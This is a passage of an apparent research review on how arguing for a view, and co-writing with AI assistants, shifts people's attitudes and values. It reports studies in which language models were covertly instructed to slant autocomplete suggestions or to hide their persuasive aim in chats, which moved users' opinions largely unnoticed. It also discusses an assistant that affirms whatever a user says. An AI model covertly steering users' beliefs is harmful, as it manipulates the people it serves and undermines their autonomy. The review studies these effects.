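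All students then rated their support for the fee rise on a scale of 1 to 9. Most had answered the same question in a survey at least a week earlier. The main analysis included 3,822 students, after exclusions for reasons such as guessing the purpose of the study.

| Group | Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | Change since the earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
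| Argued for the policy, reminded of their freedom | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for the policy, simply told to begin | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other topics, reminded of their freedom | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The students who felt freer to refuse ended up 0.03 SD less favourable to the policy than those who had received an instruction, a difference that was not statistically detectable. The 95 percent confidence interval, a range of effects compatible with the data, ran from −0.10 to +0.04 SD, which excludes effects close in size to those in earlier studies. Results did not vary reliably between laboratories, several of which had long experience of dissonance research.

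Students who felt free and argued for the policy supported it more than students who wrote the neutral essay, by 0.26 SD, or by 0.31 SD when the researchers measured the change since the earlier survey. These are intention-to-treat estimates, so they include students who refused to write or argued the wrong side. Excluding those students raises the first figure to 0.31 SD. The effect is small but fairly secure, and it did not turn opponents into supporters, since the average of 2.60 is still well below the midpoint of 5. Support also rose by 0.47 points in the neutral group, which did not argue for the policy, so nearly half of the one-point rise among students who argued for it had some other cause.

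Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones defended the older findings by pointing out that even the students who were instructed to write rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt enough dissonance to change their attitudes too. This is a reasonable objection if a moderate sense of freedom is enough to trigger dissonance in full. If dissonance grows steadily with freedom, a gap of two points on a nine-point scale should have produced some difference. The replication team replied in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) that nine earlier studies had reported even higher felt freedom among people instructed to write, and that the researchers had still interpreted the results as support for the theory.

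Another group of critics reanalysed the data and found that essay writers who felt freer had changed their attitudes more. But feeling free may not have caused the change, because the researchers had not assigned writers to feel more or less free. For example, a student who strongly opposed higher fees may have felt pushed into writing the essay and also been unlikely to change their mind.

Other objections were that the pandemic might have given students another explanation for their unease, and that a brief unrelated task before the essay might have made the topic seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues reply that the pandemic did not prevent the essay itself from having an effect. They add that if a short task beforehand can eliminate dissonance, then dissonance should be rare in ordinary life, where people are almost always in the middle of something. The older evidence is also weak.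 In about a hundred earlier studies that varied people's freedom to choose and used an essay, the median group had 13.5 people, and none of the studies had registered its plans in advance. Groups would need to be about six times as large to reliably detect an effect of typical size for social psychology.

The replication tested only one procedure, so it does not refute dissonance theory as a whole. Some versions of the theory require only inconsistency, not a sense of freedom. Students who argued for higher fees did report more discomfort than the neutral group, and considerably more inner conflict (0.58 SD). Vaidis and colleagues take this as evidence against self-perception, which involves no discomfort. However, discomfort can accompany a change without causing it. Among the students who felt free and argued for higher fees, those who reported more discomfort supported the policy less.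 Controlling for discomfort also increased the essay's estimated effect, which should have shrunk if discomfort had driven the change. But students rated their discomfort after giving their attitudes, so those who had already resolved the conflict may have remembered less of it.

Biased search is the simplest explanation that fits the results, because it predicts that writing the essay changes attitudes however free the students were to refuse. The replication did not test this explanation directly. Doing so would require another group of students who only read other people's arguments, as Janis and King's listeners heard someone else's speech. For the woman with the job offer, the finding suggests that "I only wrote it because they asked" offers less protection against a change of attitude than dissonance theorists thought. But the students rated one university policy within minutes of finishing,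 so the experiment shows a small, immediate change of attitude and provides no evidence about lasting priorities.

Another difference is that the students argued against their own view, whereas people who ask an assistant for help with a complaint or an application mostly argue for something they already want. Any self-persuasion would then make them surer of their side.

### Making a statement in public

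Other studies have tested whether it matters who will see a statement. According to the theory of public commitment, people feel bound by what they have said in front of others and adjust their view of themselves to match. In a 1992 study, Dianne Tice asked participants to answer questions as if they were introverted or extraverted. Those who did so before an audience and gave personal details later described themselves as more like the part they had played. In a 2006 study, Anita Kelly and Robert Rodriguez had participants record two videos, presenting themselves as introverted in one and extraverted in the other, and told them that others would see only one. Participants' views of themselves moved toward the video they expected others to see.

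In *Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Environments*, Gonzales and Hancock (2008) ran this procedure online. They asked 76 students to answer four questions about their lives the way an introvert or an extravert would, using real examples from their past. Some typed their answers into a private text document, which a single graduate student would supposedly analyse later. Others posted them on a public blog. All the students then rated their own personality on ten 11-point scales, for a total score from 10 (very introverted) to 110 (very extraverted).

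On the blog, students who had played an extravert scored 76.7 and those who had played an introvert scored 63.3. The researchers call this an identity shift. In the private document, the order was reversed, with 71.4 for those who had played an extravert and 80.6 for those who had played an introvert, though chance could explain that gap. The reversal matters because the study's evidence that an audience is important comes from comparing the two settings. About two-fifths of the difference between them comes from the reversal, which public commitment theory does not predict.

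Besides having an audience, students on the blog began by giving their name, age, field of study, home town and dormitory, while those writing in the private document avoided identifying themselves. Gonzales and Hancock acknowledge that attaching one's name to a statement might therefore have caused the shift even without an audience.

Walther, Liang and colleagues (2011), in *The Effect of Feedback on Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Communication*, removed the personal details and added feedback. Their 212 students also played an introvert or an extravert, either on a blog or in a private form that supposedly sent their answers to a personality-analysis program. Half then received feedback confirming the part they had played. On the blog, a comment seemed to come from a graduate student at another university. On the private form, the invented program returned an "analysis" with the same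 adjectives after five seconds. The table shows how many points higher, on an 11-point scale, the students who had played extraverts rated their own extraversion than those who had played introverts.

| Setting | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Public blog, comment apparently from a person | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Private form, result from a program | 1.20 | 0.64 |

Walther and colleagues conclude that feedback strengthens identity shift, and that feedback from a computer does so at least as much as feedback from a person. The averages fit that conclusion, but the statistical test does not establish it. The test checked whether scores rose in order from introverts with feedback, through introverts and extraverts without it, to extraverts with feedback. Scores could pass that test because playing a part has an effect, even if feedback adds nothing. A more direct method is to compare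 the gap between introverts and extraverts with and without feedback. The gap was wider with feedback by 0.83 points on the blog and 0.56 points in private, but the published averages and spreads imply a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way on both figures. The experiment was therefore too small to show that feedback from either source had an effect of its own.

The study also cannot show whether a person's comments or a program's results had more effect, because the comments appeared only on the blog and the results only in private. Any difference between them could equally be due to the setting.

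The study also only weakly supports the 2008 finding. The earlier gap on the blog was 1.34 points when divided by ten to match this scale. The new gap without feedback was 0.12 points, and the private gap was larger than the public one. The personal details may have produced much of the original shift, or the first study may have overestimated it, as small studies with significant results tend to do. Both estimates are imprecise enough that chance could also explain the difference between them.

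Even so, the 2011 experiment suggests that people can shift in private. Students who received the program's analysis felt no more exposed to an audience than students who received nothing, yet their self-descriptions differed according to the part they had played. An assistant that tells the woman she "sounds like someone who is ready to put herself first" does something similar, although the students may have seen the program as an objective measure. The researchers also describe a 1997 experiment by B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass in which a computer praised people's performance in a game. People who knew that the praise was random felt as pleased, and rated their performance as highly, as people who thought it was sincere. Users may therefore not discount an assistant's agreement, even after they learn that it would have agreed with anything.

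Extraversion is a personality trait, and none of these studies measured what participants considered important. They still resemble the woman's case more than an essay about tuition fees does, because a sentence like "I am ready to put my career first" is also a claim about the kind of person she is.

### Whether a private chat can commit anyone

A conversation with an assistant lacks much of what might make people feel bound by what they say. Usually nobody the user knows reads it, and she can delete it, start again or argue the opposite the next day. The students in the replication thought a university committee would read their arguments, and Festinger and Carlsmith's students misled someone in person. If these effects need an audience or real consequences, trying out an argument in a chat window should change people less than the experiments suggest. Someone who drafts both an acceptance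 and a refusal before choosing might not persuade herself of either.

Memory features weaken this objection. Many assistants can now use details from earlier conversations in later ones. In the original example, the woman explains her situation from scratch each time, so nothing ties her to what she wrote in March. With memory, the assistant could take a passing remark that she has always put her career second and repeat it in June as a settled fact about her. She would have to accept the description or correct it, and accepting it is easier. This would combine a record of her own words with the kind of confirmation the students received from the invented program.

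Acting on a conversation can also commit her. She can take back the relocation page while it is a draft, but not after she sends it and a future employer reads it. Once she resigns from her old job, she cannot easily return. Dissonance and self-perception could both apply to these acts even if the assistant wrote every word. However, resigning on a friend's advice would commit her just as much. The assistant contributes to the change only if it leads her to act when she otherwise would not have, or to act sooner.

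Neither reply has direct experimental support yet. Researchers could test the first by randomly switching the assistant's memory on or off for people who discuss an unresolved decision with it over several weeks. To test the second, they could have people draft a real letter with an assistant, randomly assign them to send it that day or hold it for two weeks, and measure their attitudes before the delayed letters go out. If sending creates the commitment, people who sent their letters should have moved further toward what they wrote. If both groups moved equally, and further than people who had written about something else, drafting alone would be enough to change attitudes.

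## Experiments that changed people's values by having them argue for one

Arguing for higher tuition fees can change what a student thinks of tuition fees. To test whether arguing can also change a value, researchers have to ask people to defend something much broader, such as equality or helping others, and then measure how important they consider it. Few researchers have done this. In *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022) looked for experiments since 1992 that tried to change values as Schwartz defines them, by argument or any other means, and found 25 in 14 articles. Most of these experiments changed people's ratings or rankings of values, usually by a small or medium amount. Most of the participants were undergraduates.

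### Values that nobody has had to defend

Maio and Olson (1998) proposed in *Values as truisms* that values are truisms, meaning beliefs that nearly everyone in a culture shares and hardly anyone questions. If so, values may not resist argument any better than attitudes do, even though they are closer to a person's sense of who she is. Someone who supports a carbon tax has probably heard objections to it and worked out some answers, but few people have had to explain why helpfulness matters, so they can care about it a great deal without having any reasons ready.

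Maio and Olson tested this by asking people to give reasons for their values. If a person already has good reasons, listing them should not change how she rates the value. If she has none, she must think of some on the spot, and her new rating will depend partly on what occurs to her. In the first experiment, with 77 students, some wrote down why self-transcendence values such as equality were or weren't important to them, while others wrote why they liked or disliked various drinks. Analysing the values changed the ratings. In the second experiment, with 138 students, it changed them only among students whom the researchers had not given supporting reasons, as the thesis predicts.

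The direction of the change is less clear. Russo and colleagues describe it as an increase, whereas Maio and Olson write in their summary only that the values changed. Either direction would fit the thesis, because a person who struggles to think of a reason might decide the value matters less than she had assumed. An assistant that asks "Why is that important to you?" could therefore change how important a value is to the user without favoring an increase or a decrease.

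Once people have reasons for a value, they are harder to argue out of it. Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003), in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, had students write arguments for equality, or rebut arguments against it, before reading an essay that attacked it. Afterwards, these students considered equality more important than unprepared students did, by 0.57 SD according to Russo and colleagues. In a second experiment, just reading twenty reasons also helped. Reasons seem to affect behavior too. Maio, Olson and colleagues (2001), in *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior*, found that people who had thought about their reasons regarding equality treated members of two arbitrary groups more equally than people who had only been reminded of the value.

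### Half an hour of arguing for kindness

Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014), in *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, tried to raise one value on purpose. They chose benevolence, which is concern for the people one deals with personally. In a 30-minute session, participants did four things:

1. They read scientific evidence that focusing on others has benefits, along with figures on how many people do so.
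2. They went through a checklist of common kind acts, such as offering a friend a suggestion.
3. They recalled an occasion when they had helped someone and wrote about it.
4. They wrote an essay to persuade a panel of reviewers that benevolence is important.

Across three experiments, the researchers randomly assigned 142 undergraduates to groups. The control group did equivalent exercises about how flexible personality is, so both groups spent the time reading, remembering and writing. The effect sizes in the table come from Russo and colleagues.

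| Experiment | People per group | Result | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, United States | 18 | Benevolence values rose | 0.53 SD |
| 2, Israel | 24 | Benevolence values rose, and so did willingness to volunteer to help others | 0.64 SD (helping) |
| 3 | 29 | Benevolence values were still higher at least four weeks later | 0.43 SD |

The two figures for values probably compare participants with their own earlier answers, not with the control group. Russo and colleagues report each test's power (its chance of detecting an effect of the stated size), which fits before-and-after comparisons within groups of 18 and 29. If so, the figures include any change that would have happened without the session. The groups were also small. With 29 people in each, a comparison between groups has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.75 SD or larger.

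The experiments also don't show how much the essay contributed, because everyone in the benevolence group did all four tasks. If Russo and colleagues describe the first task correctly, participants learned from it how common it is to care about others. That is information about social norms, which Arieli and colleagues conclude is not needed for values to change. A user who makes her own case to an assistant might do something like the third and fourth tasks without the first two.

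Benevolence may also be unusually easy to change. Lake and colleagues found that it was no more stable in the people who valued it most than in others. They suggest that other values may be harder to change in people who already consider them important, and cite the success in changing benevolence as possible support.

### Giving the answer that the study seems to want

A student who has just spent half an hour praising kindness can guess what the next questionnaire is about. She may then rate benevolence higher because she thinks the researchers want her to, which psychologists call a demand effect. Comparing her with the control group does not remove this effect, because the control group's exercises were about personality and gave no hint about kindness. Measuring behaviour removes only some of it, since a participant may also volunteer in order to please the researchers.

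This doubt is much older than the benevolence experiments. In the 1960s Milton Rokeach, a psychologist at Michigan State University, developed a method called value self-confrontation. The researcher gives a person feedback suggesting that one of her values falls short of her view of herself as competent or moral. This makes her dissatisfied with herself, and she eases the feeling by changing how she ranks her values. Many later experiments used the method to change values, attitudes and behaviour, and Rokeach thought it very unlikely that anything but self-dissatisfaction could explain the results.

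A master's thesis from Memorial University of Newfoundland, *Evaluation apprehension as a factor in the Rokeach Value Change Paradigm*, tested a rival explanation: that people changed their rankings because they worried about how they would look. Participants read a message that raised this worry, lowered it or did not mention it. The message also hinted that the value "a world of beauty" belonged higher or lower in the ranking, or gave no hint. Among worried participants, those who got the upward hint ranked the value higher than the others did, and still did so six weeks later. Among participants with little worry, the hints made no detectable difference. When the message did not mention the worry, the upward hint raised the value's ranking at first, but the difference did not last.

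A change that began as an attempt to make a good impression can therefore persist for weeks, so the four-week follow-up in the benevolence study does not rule out a demand effect. However, the worried participants who got the upward hint were also the only ones whose behaviour had changed after six weeks, which a wish to fill in a form correctly would not easily explain. Some people may profess a value to impress others and then come to hold it, in which case the wish to look good would help cause real value change.

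### What happens to the opposite value

Schwartz's circle implies that raising the importance of one value should change the importance of others. *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, 2009) tested this on 175 students at Cardiff University with a version of Rokeach's method. The students first ranked sixteen values, four from each end of Schwartz's two dimensions. Four of the five groups then saw an invented average ranking by other Cardiff students, which put one of these sets of four values at the top. They compared it with their own ranking, read about what people with those values are like, and explained in writing why their peers cared about those values. The fifth group did a memory exercise. Everyone then ranked sixteen different values, again four from each end.

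The table shows how many places each set rose or fell on average, for three of the groups.

| Values at the top of the invented ranking | Self-enhancement | Self-transcendence | Openness to change | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | +2.33 | −2.49 | +0.12 | −0.31 |
| Self-transcendence | −2.60 | +2.34 | −0.13 | +0.38 |
| None (memory exercise) | −0.25 | −0.06 | +0.18 | +0.05 |

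In a ranking, one value can rise only if another falls, so some drop in the other values was unavoidable. If self-enhancement had gained its 2.33 places equally from the other three sets, each would have dropped by about 0.8, but nearly all the loss was in self-transcendence, the set opposite self-enhancement. This concentrated loss did not match the invented rankings, which placed the opposite values about as low as the unrelated ones.

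Demand effects are also less likely here than in the benevolence study. A student whose peers supposedly prized ambition and success could respond only by ranking related values such as wealth and influence higher, because the second list left out ambition and success themselves. Only nine students suspected that the study was about changing values, and the researchers excluded them. But the experiment is weak evidence about arguing. Most students paraphrased the explanation they had read, so their peers' apparent opinion probably influenced them more than their own reasoning did.

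A German experiment found a similar spread using ratings, which let people raise one value without lowering another. Russo and colleagues report that adolescents who watched scenes from *Into the Wild*, a film about a young man who leaves ordinary life for the wilderness, afterwards gave more importance to stimulation and self-direction and less to conservation values, which lie opposite them on the circle.

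Bringing a value to mind can also reduce behaviour that serves its opposite. In another experiment by Maio and colleagues, students who sorted achievement words such as "ambitious" and "capable" then found more words in a puzzle than students who sorted names of food, and offered the researcher about 0.6 SD less unpaid help. The sorting task probably brought achievement to mind only briefly.

Over longer periods, children and adolescents who gave similar priority to conflicting values were more likely to report different values later, according to Daniel, Bardi and colleagues in *Value incoherence precedes value change*. They infer that an intervention on one value may change others as the person's priorities become consistent again. The study did not test an intervention, so this remains a conjecture.

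### How rarely researchers check whether the change lasts

Most of the 25 experiments measured values only once after the exercise, often within the same session. Russo and colleagues name two exceptions, the benevolence study and one in which Hirose, a Japanese researcher, asked participants to imagine how they would feel if they achieved each of their values. In Hirose's study, importance ratings rose at once, but three months later the increase remained for only three values: protecting the environment, social justice and social order. Russo and colleagues think political debate in Japan at the time could have reinforced the last two, so the exercise may not be why those ratings stayed higher. They also warn that researchers often don't publish unsuccessful experiments, which would make values look easier to change than they are.

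*Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026), a newer meta-analysis, combined 35 studies that measured values at two points in time, but its evidence on deliberate interventions is weaker than that number suggests. Interventions were associated with changes of 0.51 SD in self-transcendence, based on six samples, and 0.50 SD in self-enhancement, based on three. When only time had passed, the changes were 0.37 and 0.28 SD, and the margins of error overlap. The passage of time was also associated with positive changes in both openness and conservation, which are opposites and should not both gain in priority. The figures may therefore reflect the size of the changes in ratings more than their direction.

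### Explaining one's long hours every Sunday

Suppose a lawyer asks an assistant each Sunday to help him plan the week, and explains why he will be in the office until nine. He says he has a big trial, the partners vote in spring, and a rival never leaves early. Each time, he rehearses reasons to value achievement. If achievement rises in his ranking of values, Schwartz's structure predicts that benevolence, its opposite, will fall and that power, its neighbour, will rise, while openness and conservation hardly move. One sign of this change would be that he starts to think less of a colleague who goes home at five to coach her daughter's football team.

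The prediction depends on his reasons for working late, not on how many hours he works. If he explains that he is paying for his sister's treatment, he is rehearsing benevolence, and the same late evenings could strengthen that value, which is the opposite of achievement. If he has never asked himself why a partnership matters, he may find that he has no good answer, which could make him value achievement less.

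He may also become harder to argue with while his ranking stays the same. After six months of Sundays, he has a reply ready for any friend who says he works too much. Similarly, the students who had defended equality were better able to resist an attack on it.

Whether weekly effects add up depends on how fast they fade. Suppose each conversation raises achievement by *u* standard deviations, and a share *r* of the accumulated rise survives until the following Sunday. The total rise then levels off at

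$$\frac{u}{1-r}$$

With an invented *u* of 0.05, the limit is 0.25 SD if 80 percent of the change remains from one week to the next, and about 0.06 SD if 20 percent does. Studies disagree about how quickly the effects fade. The benevolence study found much of its effect still present after four weeks, whereas the difference in Rahman and colleagues' chatbot trial was undetectable by the next dilemma. Russo and colleagues expect repeated exercises in daily life to work better than a single session, and call for trials of them.

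*u* is also likely to be smaller in ordinary use than in an experiment. Arieli and colleagues designed four tasks that all favoured one value, and gave participants nothing that supported competing values. The lawyer may defend his ambition on Sunday, but on Tuesday ask for help with a eulogy and on Thursday ask what to cook for a friend who has just had surgery. Those conversations give him reasons to care about other people, and over a month they could offset much of the effect of his Sunday conversations. A lasting shift is more plausible in someone who repeatedly brings the assistant the same conflict and settles it with the same kind of reason.

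## Writing with an assistant that favours one side

In older experiments on arguing and persuasion, researchers often assigned participants a position but let them choose their own words. Many people now write with autocomplete, which suggests the rest of a sentence as they type. Someone who types "I think the new shift pattern is" may see "unfair to part-time staff" before she has decided what she thinks. If she accepts the suggestion, she states an opinion in words that are only partly her own. To find out whether writers also come to hold such opinions, researchers have biased the suggestions toward one side and asked writers for their own views afterwards.

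### The first demonstration

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 US adults to write at least five sentences in reply to a post about whether social media is good for society, on a mock Reddit page. About a third wrote unaided. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, about a second and a half after they stopped typing. They could accept a suggestion word by word, request another or carry on typing. Hidden instructions made the model write in favour of social media for one group and against it for the other.

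A separate group of 500 judges labelled each sentence in the posts, and the researchers scored favourable sentences as 1, critical ones as −1 and all others as 0. Posts written with a tilted assistant scored 0.29 points (0.5 SD) closer to the assistant's side than unaided posts. Haste accounts for some of this, since the gap was 0.38 points among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still 0.20 points among those who took four to six minutes. On average, people using the assistant wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and took only 11.5 percent entirely from its suggestions.

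Participants later answered a survey on whether they thought social media was good for society, because a slanted post does not prove that its writer's opinion has changed. Of those who wrote unaided, 35 percent said yes, compared with 45 percent of those whose assistant favoured social media. The favourable assistant shifted attitudes by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, a little less than half the shift in the posts.

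Few participants noticed that the assistant favoured one side. Only 10 percent of those whose own view it supported said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those whose view it opposed. These two figures are less reliable than the attitude results because they depend on what participants remembered thinking before the task. The researchers did not ask for opinions beforehand, in case stating one committed people to it. They asked at the end instead, and the answers differed by 0.14 SD depending on which assistant participants had used. Writing with the assistant had therefore also changed what people remembered thinking, and some of those it had persuaded were probably counted as having agreed with it all along. Surveys that ask users whether AI has changed their minds may be unreliable for the same reason.

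### More topics and a proper baseline

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several members of the first team, published the larger follow-up, "Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues", in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Its two experiments had 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

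In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. Some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing. Everyone then gave their opinions on testing and on unrelated topics, which were included to disguise the survey's purpose. On a five-point scale, people who had used the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position than people who had written unaided. If the ratings had a standard deviation of between 1 and 1.5 points, the shift was roughly 0.3 to 0.5 SD, larger than in 2023.

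The second experiment, with 1,097 participants, fixed the main weakness of the 2023 design by recording people's opinions weeks before they wrote. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Writers moved from their earlier positions toward the assistant's. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the shift was again almost half a point, and that about three-quarters of people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

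People who wrote unaided did not, on average, shift from their earlier positions, so putting a view into words was not enough to move the group in either direction. But the average could stay the same even if each person became surer of their own view, as it could with a mirroring assistant.

### What moved the writers

The suggestions contained arguments, which can persuade people, but the arguments alone cannot explain the whole shift in attitudes. To test this explanation, Williams-Ceci and colleagues gave a third group in the first experiment a fixed list of the assistant's arguments to read before writing an essay without autocomplete. The list affected attitudes less than the live suggestions did, although both groups saw the assistant's case and wrote an essay.

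The comparison doesn't show why live suggestions had more effect than a list. The suggestions appeared repeatedly, in the middle of a thought, and continued whatever the writer had just typed, whereas she could skim a list and forget it. Interaction can also be more persuasive when the assistant isn't drafting the user's opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a 2025 set of experiments on persuasive chats, found conversations 41 and 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, much longer than it takes to read 200 words, so the extra time may explain part of the difference.

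A second possible explanation is self-persuasion, in which writers convince themselves by choosing among the suggestions and adding their own reasons. Roughly 30 percent of participants in the testing experiment accepted none of the suggested words, yet their attitudes were also closer to the assistant's, which seems to count against this explanation. These participants chose to reject the suggestions, so they may have differed from the others beforehand. But that difference would probably hide an effect, because people in the 2023 experiment accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with them.

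However, someone can reject a suggested sentence and still keep its idea. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) sorted the text from 1,291 of the 2023 writing sessions into twenty topics, such as loneliness and global connections. For each suggestion people saw on a topic, they wrote about two more words on it themselves, not counting accepted text. This is only a correlation, and some of it must come from the writing influencing the suggestions, since a model that continues a sentence about bullying will tend to suggest more about bullying.

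The same researchers also interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of them writing with an assistant that favoured one side. One said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without the suggestions. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". A third accepted a general sentence about social media connecting people, then felt he needed to explain why he had said it and wrote about his own experience. His reasons were genuine, but the claim they supported had come from the assistant. Bhat and colleagues conclude that writers begin to ask whether they agree with a suggestion instead of what they themselves think, which makes suggestions much easier to accept. Evaluating suggestions also took time. In the 2023 sessions, people accepted about 31 percent of their text from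 the assistant but finished only 7.5 percent sooner.

If self-persuasion is the cause, an assistant that writes everything should change its user's attitudes less, as with the relocation page. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) summarises earlier work in which people felt less ownership of a text when AI wrote it than when AI edited it. Nobody seems to have tested whether attitudes also change less when AI writes the text.

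A third possibility is that writers take fluent suggestions as a sign of what most people, or at least most informed people, think. Participants in 2023 did respect the assistant, and even among those it contradicted, only 15 percent said that it lacked knowledge or expertise. The researchers did not report asking participants how common they thought each opinion was, so this explanation remains possible. But it does not easily account for the results with the fixed list, which came from the same model and should have given a similar impression of common opinion.

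Telling writers about the bias afterwards provides a more informative test. In the second 2026 experiment, the researchers told some people immediately after they finished writing that the suggestions had been biased, but their attitudes had still shifted as far as those of people who weren't told. In the Michael experiments, by contrast, the speakers' bias disappeared when they learned after writing that their listener had failed to identify Michael. If the essay writers had been treating the assistant as someone who agreed with them, or as a guide to public opinion, learning that it was biased should have reduced its effect on their attitudes. The result is also hard to explain with self-perception theory, because a writer who knows that a tool pushed her has less reason to treat the essay as evidence of what she believes.

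Biased search fits this result better. A writer who has thought of four reasons to keep standardised tests still has them after hearing that the software was slanted. Biased search also best fitted the tuition-fee replication. Still, most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them, so they may have believed that it was biased but assumed that this did not affect them. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not separate biased search from dissonance or self-perception. It could help to add a group of people who see the same suggestions at the same pace and rate each one but write nothing. If their views shifted as much as the writers' did, self-persuasion through one's own text would not be needed to explain the shift.

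### Why warnings failed here and worked in chats

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected that warning people before the task would protect them, but the warning made no detectable difference. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying "nothing helped". The researchers could have missed a small benefit, because they divided 1,097 people among several groups.

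Warnings have worked better in experiments where a chatbot openly argues with people. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of 3,208 Americans that people can prompt language models to persuade and that the models may present one side of an issue. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared two notices among 1,500 UK adults. One only identified the chatbot as AI, while the other also quoted its instructions, including one to hide its aim. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), participants read short messages implying that ChatGPT was biased against their party, and then ChatGPT tried to correct one of their beliefs.

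| Study | Task | What participants learned | Change in the assistant's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Essay with autocomplete | The suggestions are biased | No detectable reduction |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Chat | This is an AI | None of any size (13.1 points, against 12.6 without a notice) |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Chat | This AI aims to persuade you, and here are its instructions | Halved, to 6.3 points |
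| Orchinik and Rand | Chat | AI may have motives to persuade | Reduced by 48 percent |
| *Perceived Political Bias* | Chat | ChatGPT is biased against your party | Reduced by 28 percent |

The content of a warning matters. The AI label in the British experiment probably told few participants anything new, since 98 to 99 percent of them in every group already knew they were talking to a chatbot. The co-writing warning may have been too mild. Science News likened it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, although Naaman describes telling people outright that the AI would be biased. If he is right, vague wording cannot be the whole explanation, because the general warning in the American experiments worked about as well as one that named the side the chatbot would take.

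The form of the influence may matter as much. When a chatbot argues for a position, a user who has been warned can argue back. The British participants who saw the chatbot's instructions reported arguing against it more in their minds. Autocomplete continues the writer's own sentence in the first person, and she checks whether she agrees with it. Even with a warning, she has little reason to reject a suggestion that seems true to her, and she may not notice that every suggestion she agrees with supports the same side.

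Some of the protection in chats could also come from how people report their attitudes, because those who have just read that a machine will try to persuade them may not want to admit that it did. The essay writers had the same motive, but their reported attitudes shifted anyway. A fair comparison of the two settings would require one experiment that used the same topic, model and warning for a chat and an autocomplete tool.

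### Assistants that nobody has tilted

All the co-writing experiments that measured attitudes used a deliberately biased assistant, but ordinary assistants can also change the opinion a text expresses. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 UK adults write paragraphs on political proposals. They then gave the writers versions of these paragraphs by Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT to edit until the text reflected their opinion. The writers changed only 23 percent of the AI versions, and preferred the AI version to their own paragraph 63 percent of the time. Readers who did not know where the texts came from thought the people behind the AI versions held more extreme opinions (by 4.5 points out of 100) and were more confident (by 7.8 points).

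Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme. But in a follow-up study, a warning again failed when the assistant was writing on the user's behalf. Telling writers that AI tends to make them seem more extreme did not lead them to edit more or to prefer their own paragraphs.

On other tasks, an assistant may instead make writing more neutral. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use an OpenAI model however they liked. Heavy use was associated with an increase of nearly 70 percent in essays that took neither side. But the 27 heavy users chose to rely on the model, and people with no firm opinion may be more willing to let a machine write for them.

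Neither study measured what the writers believed afterwards. If people absorb the views in texts they approve, the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study should have become surer of opinions they already held, but a group average would again not show this.

### How far the results reach

No one yet knows how long the shift lasts. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reported that the first team was studying this, but the 2026 experiments again measured only short-term effects. No published co-writing experiment appears to include a follow-up. The closest figures come from the chat experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, where 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained after a month. Opinions that people helped to write might last longer than opinions they only heard argued, but this is a guess.

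No independent team appears to have repeated the attitude experiments either, or run them with a model from 2026. The effect has appeared with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it is not limited to one model. Today's models write better, which could make their suggestions easier to accept. But writers do not follow every suggestion. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in assisted writing, cites an experiment by Baumler and Daumé in which people's stories remained stereotypical even when the model suggested words that went against the stereotypes.

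The setting was also artificial. Participants wrote once, on an assigned topic, and the 2023 team chose social media partly because few people have entrenched views about it. Someone writing about her own job or marriage has more knowledge to help her resist a suggestion. She may also meet the same slant in hundreds of messages rather than in a single session.

Even a lasting shift on these topics would be a change in attitude, which need not mean a change in values. In the death penalty task, one suggestion quoted by Science News completed "In my view" with the claim that the punishment violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. A writer persuaded by this has changed her belief about American law, but may care about mercy and retribution exactly as much as before. If she had come to value mercy more, she should also judge long prison sentences more harshly, including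 in countries where the amendment does not apply. The published accounts do not report any questions about such cases.

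## A short chatbot conversation about wrongdoing, with a two-week follow-up

Teng and colleagues asked 53 young adults, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, about a range of wrongs. They asked them again two weeks later, which the co-writing researchers did not do. They conclude that a few minutes with a chatbot can durably change people's core moral values.

### Five minutes on each act

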